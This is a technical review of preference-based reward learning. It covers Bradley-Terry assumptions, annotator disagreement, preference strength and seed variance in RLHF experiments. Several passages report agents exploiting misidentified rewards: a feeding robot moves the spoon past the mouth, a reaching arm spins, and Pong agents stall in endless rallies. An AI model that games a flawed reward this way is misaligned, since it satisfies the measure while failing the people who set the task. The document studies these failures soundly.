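By Xing's approximation, the misfit left after correcting for chance corresponds to a typical error of about 0.08 in a reward gap, or two percentage points in a win rate. The square of this error, 0.007, is about as large as the average variance of the fitted gaps, which is 0.008 for this many votes and models. Even an unlimited number of votes would therefore have removed only about half of the squared error. Xing warns that limited attention may not be the cause of the misfit, because pooling votes from different people and prompts can create the same pattern.

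Scores avoid reversed totals because an item's average doesn't depend on which other items it is compared with. But limited attention affects both methods, since an annotator who overlooks a factual error when comparing two answers will probably also overlook it when scoring one.

### When people want different things

Disagreement between annotators causes another problem that recruiting more of them doesn't solve. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their average chance of winning. This ranking, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, can differ from a ranking by average benefit.

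"Distributional Preference Learning" gives the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 10 units more useful to the other 20%. Mentioning it then adds 1.2 units of usefulness on average, but 80% of users prefer the answer without it, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher. More preferences from the same users would measure the 80% more precisely but wouldn't correct this error.

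Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from anonymous preferences, even with unlimited data. Their proof assumes that each person always picks the option they like better. When people disagree, the fitted ranking is still correct under mild conditions if their deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item.

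Noise in individual choices reveals the size of the gap between two options, but Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this helps only partly. They assume that each person's choices follow their own Bradley-Terry model, with values between 0 and 1 multiplied by a consistency parameter $\beta$. An average of several logistic curves is not a logistic curve, so the pooled choices may fit no single set of rewards, or may fit misleading ones.

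The following numbers illustrate their proof for $\beta = 5$. A fifth of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. When A is compared with another answer, the minority nearly always picks A and the majority picks it 38% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers also split evenly. All the answers therefore tie in the data, although A's average value is 0.20 and each other answer's is 0.08.

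If each person answers only one query, no method can tell which answer is the valuable one. Gölz and colleagues prove that for any method there are populations in which the best policy is better by a factor of almost

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is about 2.5 for $\beta = 5$. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback can do much worse, depending on the pairs. In one of their constructions, nearly all comparisons involve a third answer, C, which the policy can hardly ever give because it must stay close to its starting point. The policy has to choose between A and B, but their rewards depend almost entirely on how each does against C. The fit can favour B even when A is far more valuable on average.

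Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that searches, without fitting a reward, for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's worst case matches the formula above, whichever pairs annotators compare.

With enough scalar scores, averaging removes this error. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores by least squares converges to the average value, because the errors caused by differences between people cancel. This requires people to report their values on a common scale. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, a low-income student can't express that the grant matters ten times as much to them as the inconvenience does to someone else. The average is also a debatable target, because it lets a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

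Giving annotators different instructions can cause the same kind of error as combining the preferences of people who disagree. For half of HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of cases, compared with 25% for the model trained on both halves. Collecting more of the same mixture would not remove this error, because the reward model would still have no information about which instruction an annotator had followed.

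Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of this range reduced the 25% to 13%, with only a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. However, the ranges may be hard to estimate from preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that different combinations of average rewards and variances can produce the same preference probabilities, and that two fixed reference points, called anchors, resolve the ambiguity.

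### Preferences without strength

Even a single person with consistent tastes may care much more about some prompts than others, and a pairwise preference doesn't record how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two language models and three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units. Model B writes slightly better answers to the other two, and each improvement is worth 0.2 units. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is clearly better.

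They prove that no algorithm can always identify the best language model from preferences between answers. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The developer has one consistent preference between language models, which amounts to adding up a value for each prompt.
- Each query compares two answers to the same prompt, and the label states correctly which is better.
- The algorithm has to succeed for every such preference and every set of available models.

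The proof uses two language models, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree on which answer is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and the other about the second. Their labels are identical, so the algorithm must recommend the same model to both developers, and that model is the wrong choice for one of them.

A defender of Bradley-Terry can reply that the second assumption is false because annotators do make errors, and the size of each gap can be estimated from how often they make them. If they picked the better answer 99.9% of the time on the medical prompt and 55% on the other two, the fitted gaps would be 6.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and model A would win. In this respect the theorem restates the earlier point that error-free choices reveal only the order of the answers.

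The best of Whitfill and Slocum's three arguments is that choice frequencies measure how easy a difference is to see, which may have little to do with how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, just as they prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. A Bradley-Terry model would give both improvements about the same reward gap, and collecting more preferences would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

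They also object that real datasets contain only one comparison for most pairs, so nobody can observe how often people prefer one item to the other. This is less convincing, because a reward model with shared features combines evidence from many similar pairs. Their third argument is that people's stated values are more tightly clustered than a logistic distribution. That is weak evidence about whether Bradley-Terry is right, because the model assumes a logistic distribution for the noise in each comparison, not for the true gaps across a dataset.

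To measure strength of preference directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. The annotators judged over 25,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and judging each pair this way took an estimated 6–10% longer than simply choosing the better answer. These judgements are graded comparisons, like the slider answers in Wilde and colleagues' study.

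Whitfill and Slocum then trained one language model with DPO on the plain choices and another with a version of DPO that fits the stated amounts. On held-out pairs, the second model's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower, which shows that the amounts contain some consistent information that the first model didn't learn from the choices. The test doesn't establish whether the second model's rewards are closer to what people truly value, because it used the same kind of label as the training. Learning any quirk in how the five annotators assigned amounts would also lower the second model's error. The two models' rewards also start out in different units, and a mismatch of scale alone can increase the error.

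Three further experiments tested whether training on amounts leads to better decisions. In the first, annotators judged pairs of simplified language models that differed on only three prompts, so they could also say which model they preferred overall. Training on amounts selected the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and training on amounts was right in 92% of those. This is the most direct evidence that preference strength matters, although training on choices alone also usually selected the preferred model.

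The second experiment treated an existing reward model's scores as the true rewards. A language model trained on the exact gaps between these scores reached a 50% higher average reward than one trained only on which answer was better. Since the gaps contained no noise, the result is weak evidence about human judgements of how much better one answer is.

The third experiment trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the human data. The table shows how often each version favoured the better answer and how often it beat GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark.

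| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Using the amounts hardly changed how many pairs the model got right, but the pairs it got right tended to be more important, as the theory predicts. The improvements were only a few percentage points, and both versions lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten.

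Separate scores can capture some of this strength. Suppose model A's correct medical answer gets 5 out of 5 and the other model's dangerous one gets 1, while on two minor prompts model A's answers get 4 and the other model's better-written ones get 5. Model A gains four points and loses two. With five minor prompts it would lose five, and scores, like preferences, would favour the wrong model. Scores therefore have the same problem to the extent that the scale is too short or annotators grade each prompt by its own standard.

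### Features that vary together in the data

A reward model may also learn the wrong reason for a correct preference. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They recorded a trained policy's behaviour with varying amounts of random action mixed in. A program then used the true reward to label pairs of recordings without error. They fitted a reward model to these labels and trained a new policy on it, using three random seeds per setting.

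| Task | Test accuracy of reward model, 52,326 preferences | Success, 780 preferences | Success, 7,140 preferences | Success, 52,326 preferences | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 4% | 5% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 6% | 44% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded behaviour took place in front of the person's face, where moving the spoon forward brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned that further forward is always better, and the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. In the reaching task, fast-moving arms happened to have slightly higher rewards in the data, and the policy learned to spin. Both policies scored well above the policies trained on the true reward when measured by the learned rewards, so weak policy training did not cause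 the failures. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this mistake reward confusion.

As in Zhu and colleagues' example, testing on pairs from the same source did not reveal the error. Comparing two spoon positions in front of the face can't show what happens when the spoon is behind the head.

The data also grew much less than the number of preferences did. Tien and colleagues compared all possible pairs of 40, 120 or 324 recordings, so 67 times as many preferences came from only eight times as many recordings. Because the labels contained no errors, about 2,400 well-chosen comparisons would have been enough to sort all 324 recordings and determine the other 50,000 answers. The results therefore don't show what 52,326 preferences would achieve if each compared two new recordings. They also don't establish a lower limit on failures in the feeding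 task, where success was still rising at the largest size.

The limit on what more preferences can fix is clearer when the reward model can't observe something that matters. In another test of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food. The policy then brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the reward model could see the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so the missing information was needed only to learn the reward.

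Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speed, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. On the itch task, success rose sharply only after the researchers added an input showing whether the robot had scratched correctly.

In a preliminary experiment, Tien and colleagues tried to fix this by adding comparisons of the new policy's own behaviour, but the policies remained poor. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten recordings from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old recordings, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Each round included only a little further training, which may not have been enough to correct what the reward model had first learned.

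Scores would have the same weakness. Perfect scores for all 324 recordings would show how much better one is than another but would contain almost no information about a spoon behind the head.

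## Do trained agents become more consistent when they get more queries?

Agents trained on more feedback usually perform better, but they don't always become more consistent. When a task is nearly all-or-nothing, the spread between runs rises as some runs begin to succeed, and falls only once most of them do. The most direct study is Makarov's bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, which concluded that extra queries reduced the spread for noisy scores but not for preferences. Five runs per setting are too few to establish this, and the results also fit the simpler explanation that preferences needed more queries before every run succeeded.

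### The Pendulum results

Makarov's main task was Pendulum, in which an agent has to swing a hanging rod upright and keep it there. The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. A program that knew the true reward gave all the feedback, in one of four forms:

- Exact scores were simply the true reward.
- Noisy scores were the true reward divided by 100 and rounded down, with an error of up to three points in either direction and a maximum of 0. True rewards ran from about −1,200 to −180, so three points were more than a quarter of the range.
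- Plain preferences always went to the behaviour with the higher true reward.
- Preferences with a margin also indicated roughly how large the difference was.

The table gives the average return (the total true reward in an episode) and its standard error over five runs. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Queries | Exact scores | Noisy scores | Preferences | Preferences with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
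| 10 | −288 ± 36 | −845 ± 231 | −1,030 ± 205 | −507 ± 238 |
| 25 | −289 ± 28 | −816 ± 216 | −369 ± 103 | −253 ± 43 |
| 50 | −253 ± 41 | −350 ± 84 | −239 ± 38 | −335 ± 41 |
| 100 | −212 ± 26 | −230 ± 16 | −432 ± 150 | −268 ± 35 |
| 200 | −182 ± 14 | −210 ± 10 | −309 ± 81 | −269 ± 53 |

With noisy scores, the standard error fell from 231 to 10, decreasing with every increase in queries. With plain preferences, it fell from 205 to 38, then rose to 150 and ended at 81. The average return followed the same pattern and was worse with 100 preferences than with 25.

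### What five runs can show

Five runs determine a standard deviation only to within a factor of about 0.6 to 2.9. If two settings have the same true spread and returns follow a bell curve, the larger estimated variance will be more than 9.6 times the smaller in 5% of cases. Four comparisons from the table can be checked against this threshold.

| Comparison | Standard errors | Ratio of variances |
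|---|---|---|
| Noisy scores, 10 and 200 queries | 231 and 10 | 584 |
| Preferences, 50 and 100 queries | 38 and 150 | 16 |
| Preferences, 10 and 200 queries | 205 and 81 | 6.5 |
| Noisy scores and preferences, 200 queries each | 10 and 81 | 71 |

The fall for noisy scores is far too large to be chance. The rise between 50 and 100 preferences also passes the threshold, but it stands out only because someone searched the results for a rise. The five query counts form ten pairs, and the probability that at least one pair would show so large a rise by chance could be as high as 10%.

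The overall fall from 205 to 81 could be due to chance, so the data don't show whether the spread with preferences fell. If the variance had followed the 1/n rule, 20 times as many queries would have reduced the standard error from 205 to 46. The observed 81 is well within the margin of error around that figure.

The last comparison is the best evidence for a difference between the formats. But the threshold assumes that returns follow a bell curve, and Pendulum returns probably don't, because an agent that never gets the rod upright scores around −1,100 and one that does scores around −200. With 100 preferences, four runs at about −265 and one at about −1,100 would give the reported −432 ± 150, so a single failed run could have caused the whole jump. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) warn in *How Many Random Seeds?* that statistical tests in reinforcement learning can be inaccurate when the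 usual assumptions don't hold.

Averages of five training runs can mislead even when the agent trains on the true reward rather than a learned one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten such runs of a simulated running robot, all with identical settings. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if they came from different algorithms.

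### Why the spread can rise before it falls

Makarov's second task was CartPole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The highest possible return is 500, and an agent that drops the pole almost immediately gets about 10. Makarov did not test noisy scores on this task.

| Queries | Exact scores | Preferences | Preferences with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 ± 3 | 113 ± 87 | 106 ± 85 |
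| 25 | 130 ± 82 | 50 ± 32 | 13 ± 3 |
| 50 | 180 ± 96 | 109 ± 88 | 201 ± 98 |
| 100 | 321 ± 96 | 42 ± 8 | 211 ± 106 |
| 200 | 371 ± 83 | 144 ± 85 | 161 ± 79 |
| 300 | 500 ± 0 | 288 ± 92 | 432 ± 61 |
| 500 | 495 ± 5 | 402 ± 88 | 450 ± 45 |

The standard error with preferences barely changed, from about 87 at ten queries to about 88 at 500. The average return rose from 113 to 402, so returns became more consistent relative to their average.

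The unrounded result for 500 preferences is 402.04 ± 87.618. Four runs with the maximum return of 500 and one with a return of 10.2 give exactly these figures if the variance formula divides by the number of runs instead of the usual one less than that. This makes the standard errors about 10% too small but doesn't affect the ratios above. Two of the results with margins also match to the last digit if four runs scored 500 and the fifth scored 160 (at 300 queries) or 250 (at 500 queries). In all three cases, the spread is the largest possible for that average when no run can exceed 500, so no other set of five returns fits.

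The ten-query result, by contrast, fits one nearly perfect run and four failures. If every run scores either 10 or 500, only a few outcomes are possible:

| Perfect runs out of five | Average return | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 108 | 88 |
| 2 | 206 | 107 |
| 3 | 304 | 107 |
| 4 | 402 | 88 |
| 5 | 500 | 0 |

One success in five gives the same spread as four. In general, if a run succeeds with probability $q$, the standard deviation of the return is

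$$490\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

The spread is 107 when 5% of runs succeed, 245 when half do, and 107 again when 95% do, so more feedback that raises the success rate from 5% to 50% will more than double it. Agents that always fail are very consistent. With 100 queries on CartPole, plain preferences had a standard error of only 8 because nearly all the runs did badly.

Agents trained on exact scores went through the same stages. The standard error of their return rose from 3 to 96, fell to 83, and then fell to zero when all five runs reached the maximum. The two formats had similar standard errors at similar average returns (371 ± 83 with 200 scores and 402 ± 88 with 500 preferences). Agents trained on preferences may have been at an earlier point on the same curve.

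The ± 0 at 300 scores also doesn't rule out failures. If each run had a 45% chance of failing, all five would still succeed about 5% of the time. At 500 queries, the difference between the formats comes almost entirely from one failed run out of five.

The same arithmetic fits a newer study with more runs. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds on simulated feedback, with ten runs per setting. In a grid with a sparse reward, they tested the method on feedback that doesn't follow its assumptions. On a scale where 100 is about optimal, their results include 20.0 ± 13.3, 50.0 ± 16.7 and 90.0 ± 10.0. These match the averages and standard errors for ten runs in which two, five or nine score 100 and the rest score zero.

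For tasks like these, the number of failed runs is more informative than the standard error because it keeps falling as agents improve, while the standard error can rise, fall or stay the same.

### What caused the failures?

Errors in the preferences can't have caused them, because the simulated annotator made none. Makarov describes a program that always preferred the behaviour with the higher true reward and split ties evenly. (As explained earlier, such error-free choices leave the scale of the reward unidentified.) The software, a library called imitation, does this only when its temperature is set to 0. By default, it draws the choices at random from a Bradley-Terry model.

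Even the default would have produced few errors. timokau (2023), in *SyntheticGatherer often gives nearly deterministic feedback*, pointed out that total rewards often differ by many units, so the better behaviour is nearly always preferred. In the library's Pendulum example, *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons*, the logged measure of how unpredictable the choices were is at most 0.03 in any round, while coin flips would give at least 0.69.

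Makarov offers three other explanations: overfitting, poor trajectories and unstable deep reinforcement learning.

Overfitting means that the reward model fits the compared pairs well but predicts badly elsewhere. The same network normally overfits less with more data, so overfitting doesn't readily explain why 100 preferences would do worse than 50. It could still get worse if more queries also meant more training steps. The library applies no regularisation unless the user adds it, so by default nothing limits the size of the reward gaps fitted to error-free answers. The thesis doesn't report a test on pairs left out of training, which would show whether the reward models overfitted.

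Poor trajectories are a more plausible explanation. If the first reward model is bad, the agent may fail most of the time, so the next pairs compare failures with each other and give little information about success. On CartPole, two failed attempts may even have the same true reward and count as a tie. A run with one seed can get stuck this way while a run with another escapes early. Scores have a similar weakness, since ten nearly identical low scores are no more helpful.

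Christiano and colleagues found evidence for this kind of problem when they collected all the queries at the start of training instead of throughout. The reward model then captured only part of the task. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

Unstable training can't fully explain the higher spread with preferences, because PPO could also have failed when the reward came from scores, yet with 200 noisy scores the standard error on Pendulum was only 10. If the higher spread is real, something about the rewards learned from preferences must have made failure more likely. Those rewards could have contained errors, differed in scale between runs, or been accurate but hard for PPO to learn from.

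Makarov also tried a much simpler task, in which the agent walks to a corner of a four-by-four grid. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each square and needs no deep network for the policy. After 200 queries, exact scores and both kinds of preference led to the maximum return. This suggests that the code worked, but the task is too easy to show which part of the process failed in the other tasks.

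### Adding a margin

A margin adds information about the strength of a preference. Makarov took the idea from the training of Llama 2, a language model from Meta. If an annotator prefers A to B by a margin $m$, the reward model predicts that choice with probability

$$\sigma\bigl(\hat r(A)-\hat r(B)-m\bigr),$$

where $m$ is 0 for slight preferences and larger for strong ones. The loss is otherwise the same as for plain preferences.

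Suppose the reward model puts A above B by 3. With no margin, the loss is 0.05, so training barely changes the rewards. With a margin of 3, the loss is 0.69, the same as for a coin flip, and training pushes the two rewards further apart. The margin works as a soft lower limit on the gap but sets no upper limit, because a larger gap always reduces the loss further. Margins therefore supply some approximate information about the size of the gap, which error-free choices lack.

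On Pendulum, margins gave a better average return than plain preferences at every number of queries except 50, and a clearly smaller standard error at 25 and 100. They did better than noisy scores with up to 50 queries and worse with 100 or 200. The standard error did not fall steadily either, and rose from 35 to 53 between 100 and 200 queries, but a change that size could easily be due to chance.

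Makarov concluded that on CartPole, margins improved the average and reduced the variance above 50 queries. The average was higher at each of these query counts, but at 100 queries the standard error was 106 with margins and 8 without. These figures are consistent with two of five runs succeeding with margins and none without, so the larger spread accompanied better results. At 300 and 500 queries, the standard error was smaller with margins.

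The simulated annotator always assigned the true difference to the correct size category. Real annotators would also sometimes choose the wrong category, so these results probably overstate the benefit of margins.

### Other control tasks

Makarov writes that Christiano and colleagues had also found no simple relationship between the number of preferences and performance. When they commented that learned rewards made training less stable, they were comparing learned rewards with the true reward, so the comment doesn't show how the spread changed with the number of queries.

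Christiano and colleagues did report how average performance changed on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 350, 700 or 1,400 error-free simulated preferences. With 700, agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human preferences did better than simulated ones on one of these tasks, and on the rest they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient.

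In a separate test with 700 labels, they replaced the preferences with the exact total reward of each clip and fitted the reward model by least squares. Preferences worked much better on the robotics tasks, the opposite of Makarov's result on Pendulum. They attribute the gap to the widely varying scale of the rewards, which made the regression difficult. On Atari games, they reduced each reward to little more than its sign, and neither format was consistently better.

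Neither Makarov's exact scores nor those of Christiano and colleagues contained noise, so feedback quality can't explain the difference between the two studies. The difference probably comes from the tasks and training methods. Christiano and colleagues averaged the predictions of several reward models, adjusted the regularisation to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss, and assumed that 10% of answers were random. All three measures help prevent a reward model from overfitting a small set of preferences.

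Newer comparisons don't have a consistent winner either. Baur and colleagues gave their method equal numbers of preferences and ratings, and averaged ten runs. In the returns below, 0 is random behaviour and 100 is about optimal.

| Task | Queries of each kind | Preferences | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 64 | 59 | 41 |
| Grid with a sparse reward | 64 | 80 | 59 |
| Grid with a trap | 64 | 78 | 60 |
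| Acrobot | 256 | 74 | 99 |
| CartPole | 256 | 92 | 100 |
| LunarLander | 256 | 48 | 57 |

Preferences did better in all three grids, and ratings did better in all three control tasks. The method assumes that people rate by dividing the range of quality into ordered categories, which need not be equally wide, so it does not treat ratings as exact rewards. This avoids some of the scale problems that Christiano and colleagues encountered.

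In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback, including preferences and ratings from 1 to 10, on ten tasks. They used 10,000 clips, far more than Makarov, and five separately generated datasets. Other kinds of feedback matched or beat preferences across the tasks. But on some tasks, such as controlling a simulated swimmer, agents trained on any kind of learned reward did much worse than those trained on the true reward, so even a large amount of error-free feedback doesn't guarantee a good agent.

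Both studies kept the number of queries fixed on each task, so they can't show how consistency changes as queries increase. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) come closer to showing this. They taught a simulated robot to stand, walk and run, adding 100 preferences in each of ten rounds and repeating every experiment with ten seeds. Some agents learned from error-free simulated preferences and others from the majority vote of 50 people.

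Returns are expressed as a fraction of those from training on the true reward. The reported spread ranged from 0.12 to 0.28 while preferences were still arriving, but only from 0.03 to 0.05 after the last round. Agents trained on preferences can therefore become consistent, but the drop can't be attributed to the number of queries alone, because the later agents had also trained for longer.

In the early period, the spread was larger with error-free preferences than with human votes on all three tasks (0.28 compared with 0.14 for walking). Later, agents trained on human votes were about as consistent as those trained on error-free preferences but performed worse, reaching 0.61 on standing compared with 0.96.

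### Good agents with bad rewards

An agent's performance does not reliably indicate how accurate its learned reward is. Metz and colleagues found that the correlation between the learned and true rewards was only weakly related to the agent's final return. A four-legged robot performed poorly although its learned reward correlated highly with the true one, while a humanoid robot came close to expert performance with a much lower correlation. Moderate noise in the feedback made the reward models less accurate but sometimes improved the agents' performance.

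Part of the reason is that the agent and the reward model normally learn together. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) first trained the two together, using simulated preferences that followed the Bradley-Terry model. Then they froze the reward model and used it to train new agents from scratch.

McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of queries on a simulated running robot, from one million to eight million steps in total, while keeping the number of preferences the same. With longer training, the first agent performed better, but new agents trained on the frozen reward performed worse. In a run with the longest training, most of the compared clips came from an agent that was already good. The researchers suspect that the reward model therefore learned little about the poor behaviour that every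 new agent starts with.

They also studied a small grid world in which the agent should stay inside a room. The first agents rarely went outside, so the preferences barely covered the area outside, and some reward models gave it very high rewards by accident. With a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the first agent, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. Averaging five reward models reduced these accidental rewards, and every new agent then did at least as well as the first. The averaging had hardly any effect on the first agents, so nobody could have seen the difference from their performance.

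This may be relevant to Makarov's results, because the thesis procedure also ends by training a new agent on the final reward model. If a few reward models contained such accidental high rewards, they could cause occasional failures. More preferences would prevent this only if they covered the missing behaviour.

Training can also fail when the reward model is fine. In the imitation library's Pendulum example, the reward model predicted 96% of its training comparisons correctly after 200 queries. A new agent trained on that model for only 1,000 steps scored −1,348, about as badly as an untrained one. The example recommends 100,000 steps for a competent agent, and extra preferences would not have made up for stopping so early.

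### Separating reward errors from unstable training

Most experiments change both the reward model and the agent's training between seeds, so they can't show which one caused the spread. McKinney and colleagues' design separates the two. They ran reward learning ten times for each setting and trained five new agents on each frozen reward, which gave 50 agents. A similar experiment could test whether more preferences make the learned reward more consistent:

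1. Record a varied set of behaviour once, and use it for every condition, so that the agent's progress can't affect which clips are available.
2. For each number of queries, say 50, 200 and 800, draw ten independent sets of pairs and fit a separate reward model to each.
3. Freeze each reward model and train five new agents on it. Train another group on the true reward for comparison.

Let $W$ be the average variance in return among agents that share a reward model, and $B$ the variance among the ten group averages. Since each group average still contains a fifth of the variance from training, the part due to differences between reward models is approximately

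$$V_{\text{reward}}=B-\frac{W}{5}.$$

For example, if $W$ is 8,000 and $B$ is 2,600, the reward models contribute 1,000 and training contributes 8,000.

If preferences work as the theory predicts, $V_{\text{reward}}$ should eventually fall as the number of queries grows, although it may rise first on an all-or-nothing task. If $W$ stays equally high with the learned and true rewards, the training algorithm is the cause. If $W$ is high only with learned rewards, those rewards are hard to learn from, even if they barely differ between datasets. Repeating the experiment with preferences collected during training would show how much instability comes from the agent's influence on its own data.

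The ten sets of pairs need to be independent. Metcalf and colleagues tested how sensitive their reward models were to the data by repeatedly drawing 100 preferences from the same 200 or so. Any two of these sets share about half their pairs, so the reward models fitted to them should differ less than models fitted to fresh data. For a simple average, the overlap would halve the variance.

The experiment also needs more runs than most papers report. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, gives a rule for comparing averages. When the standard deviation between seeds is five percentage points, reliably detecting a five-point improvement takes 16 runs per setting, and detecting a two-point improvement takes about 99.

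Detecting a change in the spread is even harder. With normally distributed returns and the same standards of reliability, detecting that the standard deviation has halved takes about 18 runs per setting. Detecting the 29% fall that the 1/n rule predicts when the number of queries doubles takes about 66. On a task where each run either succeeds or fails, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 20% to 5% takes about 75. These numbers of runs are feasible for Pendulum, because the library's example simulates nearly 4,000 steps per second, so a full training run of 500,000 steps should take only minutes.

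## Do larger preference datasets make language-model reward models more stable?

Larger preference datasets usually make a language-model reward model more accurate if the extra labels are good and cover the cases that matter. It is harder to tell whether they also make it more stable, because most studies measure accuracy and very few refit the model on fresh preferences. The few direct measurements show that reward models with nearly equal accuracy can disagree a lot about new answers.

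### What accuracy leaves out

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts the use of the Bradley-Terry model in Chatbot Arena with its use in reward modeling. Chatbot Arena had collected over 1.7 million votes on 130 language models, so each model had taken part in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. Datasets for training reward models usually compare each answer only once, so the reward model has to rely on features that the answers share.

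If the features are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the squared error still falls as 1/n. Sun and colleagues also analyse a small neural network that has to learn how the reward depends on the features. They prove that the error in its predicted choice probabilities falls at least as fast as

$$n^{-a/(a+d)},$$

up to logarithmic factors, if training gets close enough to the best fit. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $a$ is larger for smoother reward functions and for datasets with fewer lopsided pairs. With $a=4$ and four features, the bound falls as $1/\sqrt n$. With the 2,048 features of Gemma-2B, doubling the data lowers it by only about 0.1%. This is a worst-case guarantee, and a reward that depends mainly on a few features should be much easier to learn. But it shows that the 1/n rate isn't guaranteed once the network has to learn the form of the reward function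 as well.

Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred answer a higher reward. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the estimated gap between the two rewards in each pair. Suppose the true gap is 1, so annotators prefer the better answer 73.1% of the time, and the errors in the estimated gap are normally distributed.

| Preferences | Standard deviation of estimated gap | Expected accuracy |
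|---|---|---|
| $n$ | 0.60 | 70.9% |
| $4n$ | 0.30 | 73.1% |
| $16n$ | 0.15 | 73.1% |

Going from $4n$ to $16n$ preferences cuts the variance by three quarters, but the accuracy doesn't visibly change because it has already reached the limit set by the annotators' inconsistency. The variance may therefore still be falling after accuracy levels off.

### Twelve thousand runs

Sun and colleagues trained reward models in over 12,000 runs, varying the number of labels, their quality and the choice of pairs. They generated the answers with six language models of two to eight billion parameters and used existing reward models to simulate the annotators. To test a reward model, they used it to pick the best of 500 answers to each prompt and measured how much the true reward improved.

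They compared the Bradley-Terry model with a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict from an answer alone whether it won its comparison. The reward is the log-odds the classifier predicts for a win. This method ignores how strong the opposing answer was, but picking the best of 500 answers requires only their order.

With 40,000 labels, the Bradley-Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong, and worse when more were wrong. In another test, the researchers raised the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed and fairly high noise level. The classifiers did better at every size, and their average reward improved more steadily as labels were added. The researchers used five random seeds per setting to compute error bars, but their conclusions concern the averages, not whether the spread between seeds shrank.

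Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing two answers to the same prompt. The advantage was largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and it mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten answers to a prompt with the worst. They explain that larger reward gaps between paired answers lead to fewer wrong labels.

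This is consistent with the earlier result that close pairs are the most informative, because that result holds the difference in features constant. Two middling answers to the same prompt often have similar features as well as similar rewards, so comparing them reveals little about the weights. The simulated annotators could also judge answers to different prompts on one scale, which a person may find hard when comparing, for example, a good poem with a good answer about taxes.

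### Dataset size and label noise

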